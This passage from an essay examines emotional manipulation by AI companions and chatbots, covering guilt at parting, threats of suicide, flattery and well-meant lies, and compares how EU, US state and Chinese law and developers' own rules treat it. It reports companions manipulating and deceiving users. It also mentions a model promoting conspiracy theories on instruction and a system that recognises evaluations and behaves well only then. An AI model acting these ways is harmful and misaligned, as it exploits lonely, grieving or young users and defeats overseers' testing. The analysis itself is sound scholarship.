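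Legal adulthood does not settle the matter, though. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25, most of whom also shared parts of their chats. Companions coaxed them to keep talking, claimed to need their care and begged for love. One threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. The researchers recruited partly among people who had posted about their relationships online, so the study shows that this behavior can happen but not how often. A young adult in a first romance could come to believe that such threats are normal from a partner.

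Grief doesn't usually take away the capacity to choose, and it would be insulting to treat the widower as incompetent because he is bereaved. Grief can, however, give someone a powerful wish to believe. Some people use "griefbots", which imitate a particular person who has died. One user, whom Voinea and colleagues quote, knew that the program hadn't brought the man back and explained, "I just wanted to pretend it was really him". This is clearly make-believe, and perhaps consoling. But if the widower had a program that imitated his wife, a notification in her voice saying that she missed him would exploit the belief he is trying to resist. He might also choose differently a year after the funeral than in the week after it, which is a reason to make leaving easy.

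Dementia is the most difficult case. Suppose the widower develops it, and on bad days he thinks a woman is writing to him from somewhere nearby. He agreed to take part in a fiction, but he can no longer tell that it is one. The same "I missed you" that was harmless last year now deceives him, and he may wait up for her.

A view that ties dignity to the standing to hold others accountable has trouble explaining why the wrong seems to get worse as he loses that standing. Views on which people keep their dignity when their abilities fail, such as the Vatican's, do better. A consequentialist would ask whether he is calm or distressed. If each correction makes him grieve again, it might be kinder to let the mistake pass, and many of his carers would probably do so. But letting it pass is different from sending him messages that create it.

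While he was well, he might have left instructions that he would rather be comforted than corrected. These instructions deserve weight as a decision about his own life, though less if the companion now frightens him. He may also keep some abilities longer than others. On a good day he can probably still say whether he enjoys the conversations, long after he can no longer judge a subscription, so somebody else should look after the payments. Munn and Weijers use the example of friendships with cognitively disabled people to defend AI friends, but it is at least as good a reason to send him human visitors.

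### Five design features

A company can change one feature of a companion without withdrawing the rest. The table applies the Kantian, natural law and consequentialist accounts to five features, for an adult who knows he is using software. The verdicts are inferences from the accounts.

| Feature | Kantian | Natural law | Consequentialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Feigned longing** | Wrong unless he has knowingly agreed to the fiction | A lie if the company presents it as true, but not if both sides treat it as a performance | Acceptable if it cheers him up, bad if it mainly makes him dependent |
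| **Guilt at parting** | Wrong, because it works against a decision he has just announced | Wrong, because it sets his choice against his judgement | Bad as a practice, since it delays people without pleasing them |
| **Memory of past conversations** | Fine if he knows about it and can delete it, wrong if the company uses it to find his weak spots | Fine in itself, but not as proof of a shared life | Useful, though it may deepen attachment and make losing the companion worse |
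| **Constant agreement** | Disrespectful if it hides honest objections in order to please him | Insincere praise is a lie, and it damages his knowledge of himself | Pleasant at first, with likely costs to his judgement and relationships |
| **Encouragement to see friends** | Fine if it is open and he can decline | Good, because it serves real friendship | Good if it works |

Making users feel guilty for leaving is the only feature that all three accounts rule out almost entirely. A Kantian might allow it if an adult asked for a clingy character, but few people who say good night are asking the companion to talk them out of leaving.

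The harm of constant agreement is easy to underrate because agreement feels like kindness. Leuenberger points out that a companion has only the information its user chooses to give it, so it is badly placed to correct someone who is deceiving himself. It also tends not to object to cruelty that a person would resent, and the user may conclude that he has done nothing wrong. If the widower describes a quarrel with his sister, an agreeable companion will support him without any account from her. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable the companion is. That respects their choice, but the people who most need disagreement may be the least likely to choose it.

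Encouraging someone to see friends can be manipulative too. If a companion told the widower that his friends were worried about him without knowing that they were, that would be the same kind of lie as the one told to the smoker. A good aim also doesn't entitle the companion to nag him on an evening when he wants to stay in.

The three accounts also differ on some well-meant fixes. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) recommends that companions avoid displays of fear or suffering and show a secure, undemanding attachment, which is acceptable on all three accounts. But it also suggests "positive departure narratives", in which the companion goes off to explore other activities or relationships, so that the user feels less guilty about ending the conversation. A consequentialist would try this and measure whether it helped. A Kantian or a natural law theorist would prefer that the companion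 simply say good night, because a user who takes the narrative literally is being told another invented story for his own good.

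## Do current rules protect welfare, dignity or both?

A chatbot that tells someone an invented story for their own good may or may not break a rule, depending mostly on what a regulator must prove. Some rules apply only if an influence is likely to harm somebody. Others apply whenever a system uses a certain method, such as pretending to have feelings, and some require both the method and likely harm. Only a rule that forbids the method regardless of harm can prevent beneficial manipulation.

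Such a rule isn't necessarily a dignity-based limit, though. A driver over the alcohol limit breaks the law even if he gets home safely, but the law exists to prevent crashes. So to classify a rule, we need to know why it exists as well as what triggers it.

### The EU's ban on harmful manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses of AI, and two of the bans concern manipulation. Companies that break them face fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the bans. Courts don't have to follow the guidelines, but regulators are likely to.

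The main ban, Article 5(1)(a), applies only if four conditions hold together. Suppose a company offers the smoker's assistant in the EU.

1. Somebody must put the AI system on the market, put it into service or use it. The company has done so.
2. The system must use subliminal techniques, which work outside a person's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. The story about the daughter is deceptive, because it gives her mother false information in order to change what she does.
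3. The technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made. The smoker quit because she believed something false, so this condition probably holds too.
4. The distorted behaviour must cause significant harm to that person or to others, or be reasonably likely to. Quitting made her healthier, so this condition fails and the ban does not apply.

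The Commission's guidelines include almost the same case among their examples of systems outside the ban. A therapeutic chatbot uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. Its users may feel some discomfort and stress, but the Commission considers this "outweighed by the long-term benefits for users' health". The Commission is weighing gains and losses in welfare, even for a technique that works without the smoker noticing.

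Yet the Commission justifies the bans partly by dignity. It writes that they aim to stop AI from reducing people to "mere tools for achieving certain ends", which sounds like Kant. The law therefore appeals to dignity but protects it only where welfare is also at risk. This limit is defensible in practice because breaking the bans carries the heaviest fines in the Act, so the Commission thinks their scope should be narrow. Someone can think a well-meant lie is wrong without thinking it deserves a €35 million fine.

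In other respects the ban fits a concern with how people are treated. It doesn't require anyone to have intended the manipulation, so it can cover a companion app that learned by trial and error to tell users it was very worried. It also covers people who notice an influence but can't resist it. Consent matters too, since the Commission does not regard a language-learning app that uses subliminal techniques as manipulative if its users know about them and freely agree. This condition is close to O'Neill's.

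Article 5(1)(b) bans AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. Regulators don't have to show that the system impaired someone's ability to make an informed decision, because people in these groups may already be less able to make one. They still have to show that the system materially distorted behaviour and caused, or was likely to cause, significant harm, though less harm may count as significant for a child than for most adults. Loneliness does not count as a social or economic situation, since anyone can be lonely. A company that exploits it could still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

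The widower's companion probably falls under neither ban. The guidelines warn about companion apps that make users emotionally dependent and may lead to suicidal behaviour, but they say the bans don't cover a human-like companion that keeps people engaged if it isn't likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependence.

An older EU law, the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, comes closer to forbidding beneficial manipulation. It bans misleading and aggressive practices that could lead an average consumer to make a purchase or other commercial decision they would not otherwise have made, whether or not the practices cause significant harm. A gym's chatbot that invents a sign-up deadline would probably break this law even if the man who joins gets fitter. But the directive covers only commercial decisions, so it may not reach a free assistant that lies to a smoker without selling her anything.

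### Emotional dependence and the EU KIDS Act

In May 2026, Negreiro and Anaç of the European Parliament's research service noted that the EU had no specific legal framework for AI companions. That September, the European Commission proposed one for minors, the *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which is meant to protect them from risky digital services and AI systems. It becomes law only if the European Parliament and the member states agree.

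Roeingh (2026), in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, explains the part on chatbots, Article 14. AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use would have to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they could not reuse what a minor had told them in earlier conversations, except where safety required it. Providers would also have to assess the risks before release. These duties would apply to every user whom the provider had not established to be an adult, as Galissaire (2026) notes in *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?*

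The proposed rule on dependence specifies both a method, simulating a relationship, and a result, dependence. It is unclear whether dependence harms welfare. A dependent teenager might become anxious or lose friends, or she might be cheerful but unable to get through a bad day without the app. Someone who cares about autonomy would object even if she were cheerful. Because the proposal requires likely dependence rather than significant harm, it could forbid a companion that made her happier, which the AI Act does not.

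When the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, presented the text, she said that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors, according to Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux*. Her statement went further than the text. Roeingh reads Article 14 as restricting the designs that turn companionship into dependence, but not companionship itself.

### Twelve American states

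In the United States, most of the new law comes from the states. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers*, counted twelve state laws on companion chatbots by September 2026, three of them already in force. The laws have these elements in common:

- All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI.
- All twelve require a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help.
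- Ten give minors extra protection, generally against sexual content, emotional manipulation and designs that maximise engagement.
- Several forbid chatbots to pose as mental health professionals.

A company breaches the duty to disclose by failing to tell people what it must, whether or not the omission hurts them. The duty is a modest form of respect. The widower already knows that his companion is a program, so a notice saying so would not change the message "I missed you."

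California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is typical. It covers AI systems that can sustain a relationship over many conversations. The Associated Press' *California governor signs law to protect kids* reports that companies must remind users that they are talking to a chatbot, every three hours for minors, and keep a protocol against self-harm content. Users harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, as Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* explains. A user who was misled by a chatbot but not harmed could not use that right to sue.

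A newer California law, SB 1119, focuses on harm. It requires an independent audit and a yearly assessment of the risks to children, including how likely harm is, according to GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026). States can also use their general consumer protection laws. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that it had hurt children and deceived adults, according to Levy's *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

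### New York's ban on pretended feelings

New York went much further in a law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026 and that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051-B* (2026) lists twelve "unsafe" features that companies may not offer to anyone under 18. Some of them, such as promoting suicide, are obvious dangers, but about half are ordinary ways of talking to people. A chatbot may not:

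- suggest that it is human, alive or experiences human emotions;
- imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user;
- present its output as its own opinion, or make emotional appeals;
- flatter the user;
- bring up the user's emotions unprompted; or
- use personal information that the user gave it more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session.

None of these six items mentions harm. If a chatbot tells a shy 15-year-old that it missed her, the company breaks the law even if the remark gives her the confidence to make friends. In form, this is the closest any of these laws comes to a dignity-based limit, but the reasons behind it are largely about welfare. The bill's sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, presented it as protection from chatbots that "have led to tragic outcomes" (New York State Senate, *State Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduces bill*). The EU, by contrast,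 appeals to dignity but makes harm a condition of its ban.

The list also doesn't fit any theory of manipulation well. A Kantian would object to pretended feelings but not to an honest opinion of a 17-year-old's essay. *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) repeats an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank. A child mentions her peanut allergy to a chatbot and the next day asks about a chocolate bar containing peanuts. The law may stop the chatbot from using the earlier conversation to warn her. Public Citizen's *Model State Law* restricts a shorter list of human-like features: simulated feelings, simulated relationships, and nudges to come back for companionship. All three are more likely to mislead or pressure a child than remembering an allergy is.

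Business groups object to the law's reach. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)* complained that an earlier version covered every generative AI tool with a text or voice interface. The final version exempts customer service bots and some other tools that can't discuss topics outside their purpose, but still covers general assistants. Covering them makes sense because the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *2026 AI Chatbots Report* (2026) found no meaningful policy distinction between AI companions and other chatbots that people use for companionship.

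In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) makes the more basic objection that safeguards should address documented harms without cutting children off from useful tools. This calls for welfare-based limits, and it has force against the rule on memory. It would not persuade someone who thinks a company shouldn't tell a child that a program loves her even if studies find no harm.

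The law also affects adults, because companies must treat each user as a minor until they have checked the user's age, and the user's word isn't enough. If the widower lived in Buffalo and refused to prove his age, his companion would have to stop saying that it missed him. Once he proved his age, the law would let him decide whether it could say so.

### China's draft rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and engage people emotionally. The rules mix the two kinds of trigger more than the American laws do. One clause forbids harming users' dignity and mental health through verbal abuse or emotional manipulation, which covers a method, an injury to dignity and an injury to welfare. Another forbids emotional traps that lead users into unreasonable decisions. Providers may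 not make it a design goal to replace social contact, control users psychologically or get them addicted.

Several of the draft's rules apply to adults without requiring proof of harm. A service must remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and let them leave when they ask. The second duty would prohibit many of the replies that De Freitas and colleagues recorded when users said goodbye, even though the measured harm was small.

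The draft also bars services from simulating the relatives of elderly users. This would stop an elderly widower from using a program that spoke as his late wife, even if he understood what it was and found it consoling. Whether the purpose is to protect his welfare or his dignity, the rule overrides his judgement. Other clauses, such as a ban on content that endangers national security, have nothing to do with protecting users from manipulation.

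### What developers promise

Developers' own rules cover adults everywhere. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 to describe how its model Claude should behave, says Claude should "basically never lie or actively deceive anyone it interacts with". This includes white lies and false impressions created with true statements, so it rules out both the lie to the smoker and paltering. The constitution also forbids influence that exploits psychological weaknesses. These rules apply whether or not the user ends up worse off, so they work as a dignity-based limit on manipulation, though the word "basically" makes the limit slightly less than absolute.

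The constitution considers both dignity and welfare in its guidance on dependence. It allows reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, which is a test of autonomy. It also says Claude should care about users' long-term wellbeing, for instance by helping people who come to it for emotional support find other support too.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which plays a similar role for its models, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of "an agenda of its own" and counts psychological manipulation as a form of steering. A separate default rule forbids it to mislead users. Both rules concern the method of influence. In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' ties to the real world, which aims to prevent isolation and emotional reliance on the assistant. This section mainly concerns results, so it is closer to a welfare-based limit.

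Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out when a model's abilities call for extra safeguards. Since September 2025 it has included harmful manipulation. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, resulting in harm "at severe scale". This is a welfare-based limit, and harm to one smoker or one widower would fall far below it. The framework isn't meant to govern ordinary conversations, so the high threshold doesn't imply that DeepMind approves of lying to them.

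Companies can rewrite these documents whenever they like, and models don't always follow them. When Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to promote conspiracy theories, it usually did, even though its developer's constitution takes a strict view of deception.

### Sunstein's right not to be manipulated

Sunstein thinks people have a moral right not to be manipulated, and that this right has two foundations. Kantians can support it because manipulation insults people's dignity and fails to respect their autonomy, and welfarists can support it based on Mill's argument from ignorance.

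He is more cautious about writing that whole right into law, because the concept is vague and a broad right would cover a great deal of ordinary behaviour. The law doesn't punish every lie or unkindness either. He therefore suggests starting with bans on particular practices, above all those that take people's money without their real agreement, which he regards as theft in disguise. One example is a subscription that renews under a term nobody would notice.

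This legal right would not help the smoker, who lost no money. But if tricks that take people's money are like theft, a right against them could protect the man whom the gym's chatbot tricked into joining, even though he is better off as a member. Someone who takes £300 from your wallet and leaves you something worth £500 has still taken your money without asking. Within its narrow field, the right would then be a dignity-based limit, even though Sunstein has welfarist reasons for starting there.

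### The rules compared

The table sets out what triggers each rule and how it treats beneficial manipulation. The last column is an inference from the texts.

| Rule | Trigger | Beneficial manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a)** | Method and significant harm | Outside the ban |
| **EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(b)** | Exploiting a listed vulnerability, and significant harm | Outside the ban |
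| **EU KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposed)** | Simulated relationship and likely dependence; for memory, the method alone | Forbidden for minors if it is likely to make them dependent |
| **California, SB 243** | Missing disclosure or safety protocol; harm as well if a user sues | Mostly allowed |
| **New York, S9051-B** | Method alone for most features | Forbidden for minors if the method is on the list |
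| **China, draft of December 2025** | Method, harm or both, depending on the clause | Partly forbidden, for adults too |
| **Anthropic's constitution** | Method for manipulation; reflection and wellbeing for dependence | Forbidden |
| **OpenAI's Model Spec** | Method for manipulation; isolation and reliance for dependence | Forbidden by default |
| **Google DeepMind's framework** | Ability to cause severe, large-scale harm | Not addressed |
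| **Sunstein's legal right (proposed)** | Tricks that cost people money | Forbidden if it takes their money |

Only one of the European and American laws discussed here forbids a wide range of methods whether or not they cause harm, and that law protects children. If an assistant deceives an adult in New York or Paris for his own good, and he buys nothing, he has to rely mostly on the developer's promises for protection.

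### Late harms and vague methods

To enforce a rule against harm, regulators must either wait for the harm or predict it. The Commission accepts that psychological harm can build up slowly and is hard to measure, so it asks whether significant harm is reasonably likely, whether the company could have foreseen it, and whether the company took steps to prevent it. Harm is difficult to predict when no single message looks dangerous. In Roeingh's example, an AI companion remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. Each remark seems kind, but months of them might leave the child relying on the app instead of on people.

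A company could run a trial like the one Kirk and colleagues ran before release, but it would take weeks and still miss rare disasters. The company might have replaced the model by the time it had the results.

Methods are much quicker to test. A regulator could repeat De Freitas and colleagues' audit of goodbyes before a product was released. But it is hard to say what counts as a violation. In another of the Future of Privacy Forum's examples, "I'm proud of you for telling me that" might be encouragement or, under New York's law, illegal flattery. Smith and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to label manipulative replies. It is easier to recognise a chatbot's claim to have feelings, or a reply that ignores a goodbye.

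Rare violations are a further problem because New York's law covers features that produce a forbidden output "at any point" in an interaction. Suppose a chatbot claims to have feelings in one conversation out of 10,000. A company that tested 1,000 conversations would have about a 90 per cent chance of missing the claim. If the chatbot then had a million conversations with teenagers in New York, about 100 conversations would contain it. At the maximum penalty of $25,000 per violation, the company could owe $2.5 million.

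The company could get a 95 per cent chance of catching the fault by testing about 30,000 conversations, which is feasible when software plays the user. But if the program that checks the results wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 100, it will raise about 300 false alarms for every three real violations, and a person will have to review them all. A vague definition makes this problem worse. Testing before release may also fail because, as the Commission points out, a system can learn to recognise an evaluation and behave well only during it.

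According to Brinsa, California's SB 1119 requires companies to take "reasonable measures", so a careful company isn't automatically at fault for one bad reply. But a company can complete its assessments and audits while some children still get the messages the bill is meant to prevent. New York's stricter rule gives companies a reason to remove anything doubtful, and Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, says this could restrict tutoring and homework help.

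Beneficial manipulation is especially hard to police because the people it helps rarely complain. A smoker who quit because an assistant lied to them is unlikely to sue or write to a regulator, so an inspector would have to find the lie in the assistant's instructions, training or messages.
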